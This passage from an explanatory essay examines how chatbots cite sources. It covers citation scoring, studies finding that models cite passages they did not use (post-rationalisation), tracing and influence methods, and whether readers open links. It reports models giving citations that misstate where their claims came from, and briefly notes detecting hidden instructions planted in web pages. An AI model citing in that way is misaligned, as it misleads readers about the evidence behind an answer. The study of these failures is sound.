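*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this method requires about 130 times as much input per question as answering from memory, because the passages make the prompt longer.

Recent models still make many citation errors on hard questions. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real papers in three models' answers about unsolved biomedical problems. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%. In the other 15.9%, the citation pointed to the wrong paper, although another grader put that figure at 10.6%. Questions with settled answers should produce fewer errors.

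A system can also add citations after the model has answered from memory, by searching for the passage that best matches each statement. Gao and colleagues compared the two methods using a 2023 version of ChatGPT and questions based on Wikipedia. The answers contained about as many of the expected facts either way (40.4% with passages and 38.3% from memory). But the citations fully supported 73.6% of statements when the model cited while writing, and only 26.7% when the system added them later. Answers from memory probably included correct statements that no passage in the collection supported. To address this, some systems revise a statement until it matches the evidence.

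Searching for sources after the model has answered can also mislead readers about the kind of source. If the model learned the soap advice from forum posts, the search might still find a clinic's page that lists soap among home remedies. The reader would then see the clinic's web address beside advice that came from a forum.

### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures that researchers use to score the citations given by chatbots that search the web. *Citation recall* is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

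Suppose an answer has 10 statements and 12 citations. If the citations fully support 7 of the statements, recall is 7/10, or 70%. If 9 of the citations support their statements, precision is 9/12, or 75%. A system needs to do well on both, since an answer that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

Citations that support only part of a statement complicate the count. One example in the paper is the statement that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with a page cited for each half. Neither page supports the whole statement, but together they do, so Liu and colleagues count both citations as correct.

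In that study, people did the grading. Gao and colleagues automated it with a program that checks whether one text implies another. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes newer versions that use a language model as the judge or first split each sentence into separate claims.

These measures have an important limitation for genre, because the human graders judged each statement with an attributing phrase that the chatbot's user doesn't see. They had to decide whether a reader would agree with the statement once "According to cited webpages" came before it. That phrase works like David Lewis's operator "in such-and-such fiction".

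An answer might repeat a horror story as fact, as Google's summaries did with SCP entries. Say it states that a dead man's head crawls across the seabed like a crab, and links to the story, which does say this. If every sentence follows the story as closely and has the same link, the answer scores 100% for both recall and precision. It would get the same scores if the page were a coroner's report, because these measures test whether the page supports the answer and ignore what kind of page it is. Adding "in a horror story" would make the answer less misleading but could lower its score. If the passage given to the grader left out the site's disclaimer, a strict grader would mark those words as unsupported.

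Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it. Their benchmark detects this by separately scoring fluency and agreement with a reference answer. Comparison with a reference answer would also expose the horror story, but most questions people ask a chatbot don't have a reference answer.

Grading methods from 2026 still focus on whether sources support claims. *InsightRAG* (2026), a system for writing scientific surveys, gives its grading model the instruction "Judge only whether that paper supports the claim." *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) has a grading model decide whether each document fully, partially or not at all supports a statement. Judging support alone is a sensible way to test citations, since also considering whether the claim is plausible would mix two questions. But training a model to raise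 these scores doesn't reward it for mentioning that a source is fiction.

Researchers could count such mentions separately. If 3 of the 10 statements in the earlier example came from stories or jokes and the answer indicated this for one of them, it would have marked a third of the statements that needed marking. Its recall would still be 70% and its precision 75%.

Recall and precision also don't account for the sources that an answer leaves out. Potthast (2025), in *About Authenticity in Information Retrieval*, notes that a citation makes a statement checkable but often leaves it unclear which sources the system discarded in favour of the cited one. If five pages say that soap does nothing for cramp and one says that it helps, an answer citing only the one gets a perfect score on both measures. A list of search results would probably have shown the reader some of the five.

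A label on a source can affect whether a model cites it. Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, gave three models sets of documents in which only one contained the answer. One version of the test labelled that document "LLM" and the others "Human", and another swapped the labels. The text stayed the same, but the average share of GPT-4's citations that went to the document with the answer rose from 59.7% with the "LLM" label to 65.9% with the "Human" label. The other two models also favoured documents labelled as human. All three models are now old, but developers who label retrieved pages by type should check whether the labels change what their models cite.

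### Did the model use the page it cites?

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation *faithful* if the model relied on the cited document. Up to 57% of the citations in their experiment were not faithful. They call it *post-rationalisation* when a model cites a document that agrees with what it had already learned.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with an added control. In one case, they asked a Qwen model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary instead.

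Citations moved in this way for 14%, 9% and 15% of statements in three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% in a set based on other web pages. The researchers also tested three search agents that other teams had built from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two had about the same rate as the original model and one was slightly worse, so rewarding correct answers had not made their citations more faithful.

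Khan and Bhuyan's experiment shows that a few matching words can attract a citation, but it doesn't quite establish their conclusion that about one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. The model may still have used the Ledger article when it first cited it. Conversely, a model that answered from memory but kept the same citation would pass the test.

A more direct test is to change the facts in the retrieved passages. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a date that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false date, and had answered from memory if it repeated the original.

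Among the clear results, the share of answers that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest of five Qwen models to 13.3% for the largest, and was 15.7% for one of Meta's Llama models. The four larger models still cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, even though the passages by then gave a different date.

The largest Qwen model relied on memory 8.5% of the time when the false date was two to five years off, and 17.6% when it was more than a century off. Relying on memory is reasonable when the date in a passage is absurd, so the figures for very wrong dates probably overstate how often this happens with ordinary pages. In about a quarter of the cases, the largest Qwen model gave an answer that was more useful than either expected response. It included both the date in the passage and the date from memory, with a note that the source seemed to be wrong.

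Automatic checks of whether a cited page supports a claim did no better than guessing at identifying claims that came from the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues' explanation is that a model answering from memory cites a page that agrees with its answer. This is a good explanation for normal use, where even a perfect check would find that the page supports the claim. It doesn't fully explain this experiment's result, because the edited passages contradicted the claims from memory and a good checker should have detected the contradiction.

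A reader who opens a cited page and finds the answer's date there has evidence for that date, whether or not the model used the page. That question matters more to a reader who doesn't open the link. A model that writes first and looks for sources afterward can often find a page that supports a false claim, so the link alone is weak evidence that the claim is true. To fix a bad answer, developers also need to know what caused it.

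### Removing passages to see what changes

ContextCite looks for the cause by experiment. It divides the retrieved text into *sources*, usually single sentences, and removes a random selection of them. It then measures how likely the model would be to write the same statement from what remains. After repeating this many times, it fits a simple formula to the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ.

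Here *p* is the probability of the original statement, and each *v* is 1 if the source is present and 0 if it is missing. Each weight *w* measures how much a source contributed, and *b* is the value with no sources. The formula is *linear*, meaning that it adds up the sources' contributions. To allow this, the left-hand side converts the probability, which lies between 0 and 1, into a number of any size.

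Suppose a chatbot read two sources before it wrote the sentence about soap. The weight of the forum post is 5, the weight of a clinic's page is 1, and *b* is −4. With both sources, the total is 2, which gives a probability of 88%. Without the clinic's page, the total is 1 and the probability is 73%. Without the forum post, the total is −3 and the probability is 5%. The sentence therefore came mainly from the forum post, even if the chatbot cited the clinic.

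The fitting method sets most of the weights to zero. This works because a model often relies on only a few of its sources for a given statement, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes. In one example with 98 sentences, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32 trial removals. That is still 32 extra runs of the model for one answer. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which a chatbot's owner may not provide.

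If a model misreads a sentence, a search for sources that support its claim may find nothing, but ContextCite can identify the sentence it misread. It can also detect instructions hidden in a web page to control the answer. In tests of two kinds of attack, it ranked the hidden text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. *ProvenAI* (2026) uses a simpler version that removes one source at a time. It reports each source's influence separately from whether the answer is correct and whether the citations match the expected ones.

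Duplicate pages cause problems for these methods. If two pages say the same thing, removing either one changes little because the other is still there. Removing pages at random helps, since both will be missing in about a quarter of the trials, but a formula that adds separate contributions can't show that either page alone would have been enough.

Claims the model makes from memory are another difficulty. If the model would have written the statement without any sources, every weight should be close to zero. But Abbas and colleagues found that removing one passage at a time identified such claims poorly, scoring between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparing the probability of the disputed date with and without the passages scored 0.79 on average, which they still consider too inaccurate to act on.

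### Matching the wording to the training text

When an answer comes from training alone, there are no retrieved passages to remove. The most direct way to look for its origin is to search the training text for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training text. The largest model's training text contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

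OLMoTrace works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest sequences of words in the answer that also appear in the training text. An alphabetical index lets it look up any phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.
2. It keeps the sequences that are long and contain unusual words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each sequence.
4. It merges overlapping sequences and repeated documents.
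5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and answer.

The slowest steps take about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. On average, GPT-4o rated the top-ranked document's relevance at 1.82 out of 3.

The user can open a matching document and, for most web pages, find the address of the original. This can reveal the document's genre. For example, when an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" matched a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

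The soap sentence shares the words "a bar of soap in the bed" with the kitchen fitter's post. If the post were in the training text, OLMoTrace might find it, along with other pages that use the same phrase. But it would not match the post to a summary that recommended "keeping soap under the sheets". Missing paraphrases is a serious weakness because chatbots rewrite most of what they use.

OLMoTrace can fail to trace copied code when variables and functions have been renamed, because each new name interrupts a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose names had been deliberately changed. The tool did well on pieces of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name, but poorly on pieces longer than 15 tokens.

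Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the matching documents as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it. The tool also needs the complete training text, which many developers keep secret.

### Estimating a document's influence

*Influence functions* address the cause more directly. They estimate how much worse a model would be at producing an answer if a particular document had been missing from its training. Training the model again without the document would test this, but nobody could afford to do that for billions of documents. The estimate uses the formula

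*I*(*z*, *z*′) = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

Here *z* is the training document, *z*′ is the answer, and *L* is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. The *gradient* ∇*L*(*z*) lists how the loss on the document changes as each of the model's weights changes, and ∇*L*(*z*′) does the same for the answer. *H* is the *Hessian*, which describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. Multiplying the document's gradient by the inverse of *H* estimates how the weights would shift, in direction and relative size, if the document were missing. Multiplying the result by the answer's gradient estimates how that shift would affect the answer. The superscript T means that this second step multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results.

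For a model with a single weight, if the gradient is 3 for the document and 2 for the answer, and the curvature is 6, the influence is 2 × 3 / 6 = 1. Dividing the influence by the number of training documents estimates how much the loss on the answer would increase if the document were left out. A positive influence therefore means the document helped the model produce the answer.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, explain that the formula assumes training has ended at the bottom of a bowl-shaped valley in the loss, which is rarely true of neural networks. *H* also has a row and a column for every weight in the model, so researchers have to approximate it. Checking the estimates is expensive too. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which used influence functions to study how models learn grammar, reports spending about 5,700 hours of GPU time on retraining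 models to validate them. (GPUs are the chips used for training.)

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the documents that teach a model a fact. They trained small models with and without sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and selected the facts that were learned only when those sentences were included. They used three approximations of influence functions to find the ten most influential sentences for each fact. At best, 35% of those sentences mentioned both parts in one collection of training text, and 26% did in Wikipedia. The results were much better for some points of grammar, reaching 86% for one construction.

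For the Wikipedia model, the most consistent approximation mostly returned sentences that mentioned only one part of the fact. These may not all be mistakes, since a model that often sees "Paris" in training may guess it when asked about a capital. Removing the supporting sentences also lowered accuracy on the Wikipedia facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the models had evidently learned or guessed many of the answers from other text. A chatbot may therefore have no single source to name for a fact it remembers, although these experiments used models far smaller than current chatbots.

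### Training models with the names of sources

A developer can also try to teach a model where its knowledge comes from. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) inserted an identifier into the text of each training document. They then trained the model on sample questions whose answers ended with the source document's identifier, and tested it on documents that the samples hadn't covered. The model learned to cite reasonably well, but all the documents consisted of simple facts about invented people.

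Real documents proved much harder. Huang and colleagues used Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and some invented documents, and added each document's title to the end of its text. On questions about the papers and the invented documents, only 2.4% of the model's citations were correct.

The improved method adds training text that links documents and their contents in both directions. Some of it names a document and asks about its contents, and the rest gives answers that combine facts from several documents and cite their titles. This required about seven times as much text as the original collection. It raised citation precision to between 24% and 33% on four sets of questions, so most of the citations were still wrong.

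The model had learned the titles better than these figures suggest. In a separate test on the invented documents, it named the right title 95% of the time when given the whole document, but 54% when given only the question and its own answer. Citing from memory worked better than retrieval when the search results were poor, and worse when they were good. Combining the two generally worked best.

A related technique, *metadata conditioning*, uses web addresses to help a model learn. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put a site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. They didn't train the model to predict the addresses. On a set of standard tests, one model trained this way did as well as an ordinary model trained on 50% more text.

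On a test of common knowledge, the model got 60.9% of questions right when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with the address of the anonymous forum 4chan. This is evidence that models can learn to associate a site with the kind of content it publishes. But the training doesn't teach the model to name a site, so it can't be expected to tell a reader where a claim came from.

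Adding web addresses to training documents seems to help models more than adding broad labels. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses made training more efficient, while labels for a page's topic and format made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found a benefit only from fine-grained information about documents. The result for format labels is a little discouraging because they are close to genre labels. However, both studies measured how quickly models learned, not how well they could identify the kind of source they were using.

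### Content credentials and watermarks

*Content credentials* record how a file was made. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. When a camera or editing program saves a file, it can attach a record of what it did, a digital fingerprint of the content, and a signature. Software can later check who signed the record and whether the content has changed.

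Signed provenance records work better for photographs than for sentences in a chatbot's answer. A system that converts a page to plain text normally drops the record before the model writes anything. Even if the record survived, it wouldn't establish the genre or truth of a claim, because novelists and reporters can both sign their work.

A *watermark* in text is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding words determine which half of the possible next tokens are "green" and which half are "red". The model slightly favours green tokens. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of 7. A text with 140 green tokens almost certainly has the watermark.

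If someone paraphrases the text, perhaps only 60 of the original tokens keep their pattern. At the same rate as before, 42 of them will be green, as will about half of the 140 new tokens. The total of 112 is less than two standard deviations above what chance would produce, which is too little to detect the watermark with confidence. Even an intact watermark identifies only the model that wrote the words, not the source of the claim.

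An author's style is also a clue that is easily lost. Potthast describes software that replaced about 3% of the words in a text, mostly with synonyms, until another program no longer recognised it as the work of the same author. Human readers might still have recognised the author, but a chatbot usually changes far more than 3% of the words. Names, dates and places survive paraphrase much better, so a reader can usually search for them.

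### Classifying pages by genre

Several of the techniques above lead to a page that a person could classify by genre, but none identifies the genre itself. Software can do this by learning which features go with each genre from pages that people have labeled as news, forum posts, fiction and so on. Given a new page, the program estimates how likely each genre is. Developers can also ask a language model to identify a page's genre.

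The accuracy of these classifiers depends heavily on the list of genres. Telling forums from news is easier than choosing among 20 genres. The people who label the examples also disagree about borderline cases, which limits how well a program can match their labels. Accuracy on one list of genres is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on another.

A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still make many mistakes on rare genres. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 pages are fiction, and that a classifier recognises 90% of the fiction but wrongly labels 5% of the other pages as fiction. It will label 18 fiction pages and 49 other pages as fiction, so only 27% of the pages with that label will be fiction. Readers who kept seeing "fiction" beside ordinary news reports would soon learn to ignore the label.

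A page's address is often a better guide to its genre than its text. A program that reads only the text could easily mistake the SCP stories for reports, but checking the address against a short list of sites that publish fiction or satire would identify them immediately. Such a list can't cover every site, and it helps little with platforms that host many genres.

Classifiers also label whole pages, while chatbots usually repeat single claims. A classifier could have correctly labelled the *Business Insider* article about glue on pizza as news, but the advice in it was still a joke. To label the claim correctly, a system would have to detect from the text that the article was reporting somebody else's mistake.

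## Whether citations give readers back what they lost

A reader who opens a citation can get back nearly everything the chatbot removed. If the advice about putting soap in the bed links to the kitchen fitter's post, one click shows her the forum, his doubts, the joke about his wife and any replies. This works only if the answer has a link, the linked page contains the claim, and she opens it. If she doesn't open it, she has to work out what kind of source it is from the link itself, which often shows only the name of a site.

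### How often answers include links

In 368,644 exchanges, Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of answers invoked an outside authority, but only 1.33% included a written-out web address. When they also counted clickable words and lists of sources that the platform had saved separately from the text, the share of answers with something to inspect rose only to 1.46%.

The 31.9% is probably too high. In a small check of the answers the software had flagged, only about two-thirds invoked an authority, which would lower the share to about 21%. Even then, 16 answers would invoke an authority for every one that included a web address.

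The 1.33% is too low, perhaps by a lot, because the saved records leave out some links. Perplexity, a search service, normally puts numbered citations in its answers, yet only 0.5% of its answers in the collection contain a web address. Shared Perplexity and Grok conversations keep some of their source lists, but shared ChatGPT and Gemini conversations have no comparable field. Biswas and Lin's study is therefore better evidence that chatbots often mention authority without identifying it than that they rarely show links.

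Google's AI Overviews nearly always have links. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) collected 7,583 of these summaries in March and April 2026. Every one cited at least one page, and the median was eight. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September and found no citations in 9% of the Overviews. Many of the questions were long, and the share was 6% among the shorter ones.

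An Overview with eight links can still contain uncited sentences. In the health study, about a fifth of all statements were factual claims without a citation. A reader who sees links throughout an answer could easily assume that they also support the uncited sentences.

### Whether the cited page supports the claim

Petrova (November 2026) reported in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* that the pages Google cited did not support one in nine claims in its AI Overviews. The figure comes from Xu and colleagues, who used a language model to split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the cited pages. The pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. For example, one Overview said that Artemis II orbits the Moon, but a page it cited described the spacecraft looping around the Moon without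 entering orbit.

The true rate of unsupported claims could be lower than 11%. Xu and colleagues didn't read pages on YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, and many of the unsupported claims came from Overviews that cited at least one such page. If the unread pages supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts also changed after Google wrote the Overview but before the researchers fetched the page.

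Agnoli and colleagues got a much worse result for health. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of cited statements, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. One Overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, which none of the cited pages advised. Yet in Xu and colleagues' study, health was the best category, with 94.8% of claims supported.

The two studies used different samples and counted different units. Xu and colleagues' health figure comes from only 74 Overviews, on topics that were popular that day, while Agnoli and colleagues' questions came from a set designed to test medical chatbots. Xu and colleagues also counted single facts, whereas Agnoli and colleagues kept longer statements whole. If 89% of facts have support and errors are spread evenly, a statement containing four facts has a 0.89⁴, or about 63%, chance of being fully supported.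 But errors aren't spread evenly. About 42% of Xu and colleagues' Overviews had no unsupported claims, nearly twice the share that an even spread would produce, so counting single facts explains only part of the gap.

Xu and colleagues also counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the Overview supported it, even if the link was next to a different sentence. That is a fair test of whether Google invents things, but it overestimates how often a reader who opens one link will find the claim there.

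In an earlier test, chatbots had to identify the source of a given text instead of citing sources for their own claims. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight chatbots excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025). The chatbots answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 linked to error pages.

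All of these services have changed since then, and few people use a chatbot to identify an excerpt that an ordinary search would find. Dead links, at least, seem to be rare in Google's Overviews, since Xu and colleagues got text from more than 99% of the cited pages they tried to fetch.

The Tow Center also found that some services cited copies of articles on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the newspapers that had published them. Even when the link works and the text supports the claim, the site's name misleads the reader about who reported the story.

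### Whether readers open the links

People open fewer pages when Google answers them directly. Wang and colleagues' field experiment of August 2026 followed 1,100 people as they used Google in their everyday browsing. Lazuk (2026) reports in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"* that removing the AI features raised the share of searches that led to an outside site by 8.8 percentage points. Giving people only AI Mode, Google's conversational search, lowered it by 18.8 points. If people had switched from clicking search results to clicking citations, the share would have stayed about the same.

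An earlier randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which Xu and colleagues describe, found that Overviews reduced clicks on unpaid search results by 38%. The Indian School of Business's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* adds that people were about equally satisfied with and without the summaries.

The Pew Research Center recorded people's actual searches in March 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that 8% of users who saw a summary clicked an ordinary search result, and that those who saw none did so nearly twice as often. Pew's own report found that people clicked links inside the summaries in about 1% of visits, which is the most direct measure of how often they open the citations. The randomised experiments are better evidence that summaries reduce clicking than Pew's comparison of users who did and didn't see one, because Google is much more likely to show a summary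 for a question than for other searches, and questions may need fewer clicks anyway.

Losses for individual sites are harder to establish. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that Overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) gives a University of Washington estimate of about a 5% loss in visits from search, based on a measure that Google disputes.

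People often leave a search page without clicking even when they have no complaint about it, for example because it already showed the football score they wanted. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* quotes an analysis in which as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to a public website. A low average click rate also doesn't show whether people open links when a claim surprises them or their health depends on it, which is when the source matters most.

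A better display might persuade people to look at sources. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), 394 Americans researched a policy question with a chatbot and wrote a short essay. One group saw no sources. The others saw the same details (title, site name and a snippet of text) in one of four displays. Two displays kept the details visible, one below the answer and one in a sidebar. The third hid them in a list that people had to expand, and the fourth showed each source's details when people hovered over its citation.

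People moved the pointer over the visible source cards about 24 to 27 times on average, compared with 4 to 5 times for the hidden ones. But in every group they clicked less than once on average, from 0.32 clicks per person with the pop-up cards to 0.85 with the expandable list. Hover counts probably overstate interest, since a pointer can pass over a visible card by accident while someone scrolls.

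A second experiment in *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) gave 372 people a stronger reason to open the sources by requiring their essays to cite at least four of them. The table gives averages per person.

| Display | Hovers over source cards | Times a source was open for reading | Total reading time | Citations in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expandable list | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 seconds | 5.4 |
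| Pop-up cards | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 seconds | 5.4 |
| Below the answer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 seconds | 5.5 |
| Sidebar | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 seconds | 5.5 |

With the pop-up cards, people had to cite four different sources but opened a source only 1.2 times on average, so the average person must have cited nearly three without opening them. They had at least seen a title and a snippet, which may be all that many people want from a source. The display that hid the details led to the most reading, perhaps because people who had bothered to expand the list were more willing to continue.

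People can also question the chatbot instead of opening a link. In the conversations Biswas and Lin studied, 28.7% of replies to checkable claims asked for support ("What is your source?") or disputed the answer. This figure doesn't measure how often people check sources, because someone who disputes an answer may be relying on memory, and someone who looks up the claim without saying so is counted as accepting it. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is also asking the same system that made the claim.

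Users were more likely to question an answer if it contained a web address. Relative to acceptances, requests for support were 1.73 times as common as for other answers, and disputes were 1.86 times as common. The links may have prompted people to think about evidence, or chatbots may have added links more often on subjects that people argue about.

### What unopened citations do to trust

A citation can affect a reader who never opens it. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with relevant citations, random citations or none. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who opened the citations trusted the answers less.

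The first result is better supported than the second, because the researchers controlled which citations people saw, but people chose whether to open them. Those who opened them may already have been suspicious, so opening the links may not have caused all of the drop in trust.

In a large randomised experiment, Li and Aral also found that citations increased people's trust in AI search results, even when the links were wrong or invented. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) likewise reports that references significantly increased trust.

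In the health study, answers with citations were no more accurate than those without, so their accuracy gave readers no reason to trust them more. Agnoli and colleagues scored the Overviews against doctors' lists of what a good answer should and shouldn't say. Overviews with citations earned 39.2% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those without earned 40.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Overviews without citations tended to answer longer and riskier questions, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. But among all the Overviews, those whose statements had better support from the cited pages were no more accurate either.

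This may be because the model writes from memory and then finds pages to cite, as some models did in the experiments on changed dates. It may also be because the Overviews lost points mostly for what they left out, and an answer can have a good source for every sentence but still omit a warning that a patient needs.

Citations can help people reject wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a chatbot's help, and people relied less on its wrong answers when it provided sources. This is compatible with the finding about random citations, because a relevant source gives readers who open it a chance to discover that the answer is wrong, while the link alone reassures those who don't. Whether citations improve discernment therefore depends on how many readers open them, and outside experiments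 very few seem to.

Not every study finds that citations increase trust. In He and Liu's first experiment, none of the four source displays made the chatbot significantly more credible than the version without sources. People who saw the sidebar did change their agreement with the policy more. This is one of 72 estimates in the analysis, so it may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to measure changes in people's beliefs as well as their stated trust in a chatbot.

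### What a site name tells people who don't click

Low click rates matter less if readers can learn the kind of source without clicking. Most people know what sort of page a link marked "Wikipedia" or "Reddit" leads to. Students and fact-checkers both found the publisher's name more useful than a page's layout, and a citation can still show that name. A reader can also look up an unfamiliar name without opening the page, as a fact-checker would.

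He and Liu's second experiment partly supports this reply. A language model graded the essays for critical thinking. People with the sidebar scored lower than people with the expandable list when the chatbot provided few citations, but higher when it provided many. The two groups would have scored the same at roughly 18 citations, and the average participant saw about 26. People with the sidebar opened fewer sources, so the benefit probably came from seeing the titles, names and snippets next to the answer. The researchers didn't test whether the sidebar helped people tell good sources from bad ones.

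A site's name helps only readers who recognise it. In Xu and colleagues' collection, the hundred most frequently cited sites accounted for 57% of the citations. The rest were spread over more than 7,000 sites, and Google cited most sites only once in the 40 days. YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Reddit made up about 14% of citations, and their names indicate where something appeared but not whether it was a lecture, an advertisement or a joke. A reader who recognised only the top hundred sites could therefore infer the genre from the name for at most about 43% of the citations, which is the 57% minus the 14% from those four platforms.

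That is still far better than relying on clicks. Take the invented chatbot that draws on an encyclopedia, a forum and fiction. At the original stakes, its reader averages 0.14 per question if she can't see the kind of source and 0.40 if she always can. If names reveal the kind for 43% of claims, she averages

0.57 × 0.14 + 0.43 × 0.40 = 0.25.

If she has only numbered links and opens 1% of them, she averages just over 0.14. This assumes that every claim has a correct citation and that she recognises all three kinds of source equally often. In practice, she probably recognises encyclopedias more often than sites that publish fiction, and labels help her most by letting her avoid fiction.

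Some site names are misleading. "SCP Foundation" sounds like a charity or a research institute, but the site publishes horror stories. A reader who saw that name next to a claim about a dead man's head crawling across the seabed would have to open the page, or already know the site, to find that out. The name "American College of Pediatricians" also misled most of the students in Wineburg and McGrew's study, even though they could see the whole site.

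A familiar name can also give readers too much confidence in a claim. A BBC report quoted in Columbia Journalism Review found that audiences are more likely to trust an answer that cites a brand like the BBC, even if the answer is wrong. Readers have good reason to trust the BBC, but that doesn't mean the chatbot has reported it accurately. Similarly, readers who saw *Business Insider* cited beside the advice to put glue on pizza could not tell from the name that the article was about a mistake.

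Readers learn least about an individual claim from a site's name when the site has many contributors. Seeing the forum's name beside the advice about soap would alert the reader that it came from an ordinary member of the public, but she still wouldn't know that he fits kitchens or that he had started drinking more water that week.

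## Should models say what kind of source they are relaying?

A chatbot that retrieves the kitchen fitter's post has his trade and his doubts in the text it is working from, and it could pass them on in a few words. The proposal that models should do this can be put as a rule:

A model should state what kind of source a claim comes from, next to the claim, when knowing this would change how a reasonable reader takes it.

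The rule doesn't cover calculations the model does itself, or facts as settled as the boiling point of water. It doesn't require a link, though an answer can include both a link and a mark showing the kind of source. It also doesn't specify what the mark should look like, which affects how useful it is to readers.

### One answer in four forms

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot what helps people sleep. The chatbot draws on an encyclopedia entry (made up for this example), the kitchen fitter's post, the Bible and a children's novel, and answers without any marks:

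> Going to bed at the same time each night makes it easier to fall asleep. A bar of soap in the bed may prevent cramp. People who do physical work sleep well, whether they eat little or much. Breathing the scent of a large field of poppies sends people to sleep.

The third sentence comes from Ecclesiastes 5:12. The fourth comes from L. Frank Baum's *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, in which Dorothy falls asleep among poppies and nearly dies. A current model would probably recognise the scene, but someone who hasn't read the book could easily believe the sentence, because opium comes from poppies.

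The first form of marking puts an *attributing phrase* in each sentence:

> Going to bed at the same time each night makes it easier to fall asleep, according to an encyclopedia. A kitchen fitter on a forum thinks a bar of soap in the bed may have stopped his cramp. According to the Book of Ecclesiastes, people who do physical work sleep well, whether they eat little or much. In *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, breathing the scent of a large field of poppies sends people to sleep.

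The second leaves the sentences alone and adds a *source label* after each:

> Going to bed at the same time each night makes it easier to fall asleep. (Encyclopedia) A bar of soap in the bed may prevent cramp. (Forum post) People who do physical work sleep well, whether they eat little or much. (Scripture) Breathing the scent of a large field of poppies sends people to sleep. (Fiction)

The third quotes the sources:

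The wording of a statement about sleep can suggest what kind of source it comes from. "Going to bed at the same time each night makes it easier to fall asleep" reads like health advice, while "I was getting cramp in my calf every night and a mate told me to put a bar of soap in the bed. My wife thinks I've lost it. I think it's working??" reads like a forum post. "The sleep of a labouring man is sweet, whether he eat little or much" is from Ecclesiastes, and the description of poppies, "their odor is so powerful that anyone who breathes it falls asleep", is from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*.

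The fourth sorts the claims into blocks:

> Reference works: Going to bed at the same time each night makes it easier to fall asleep.
>
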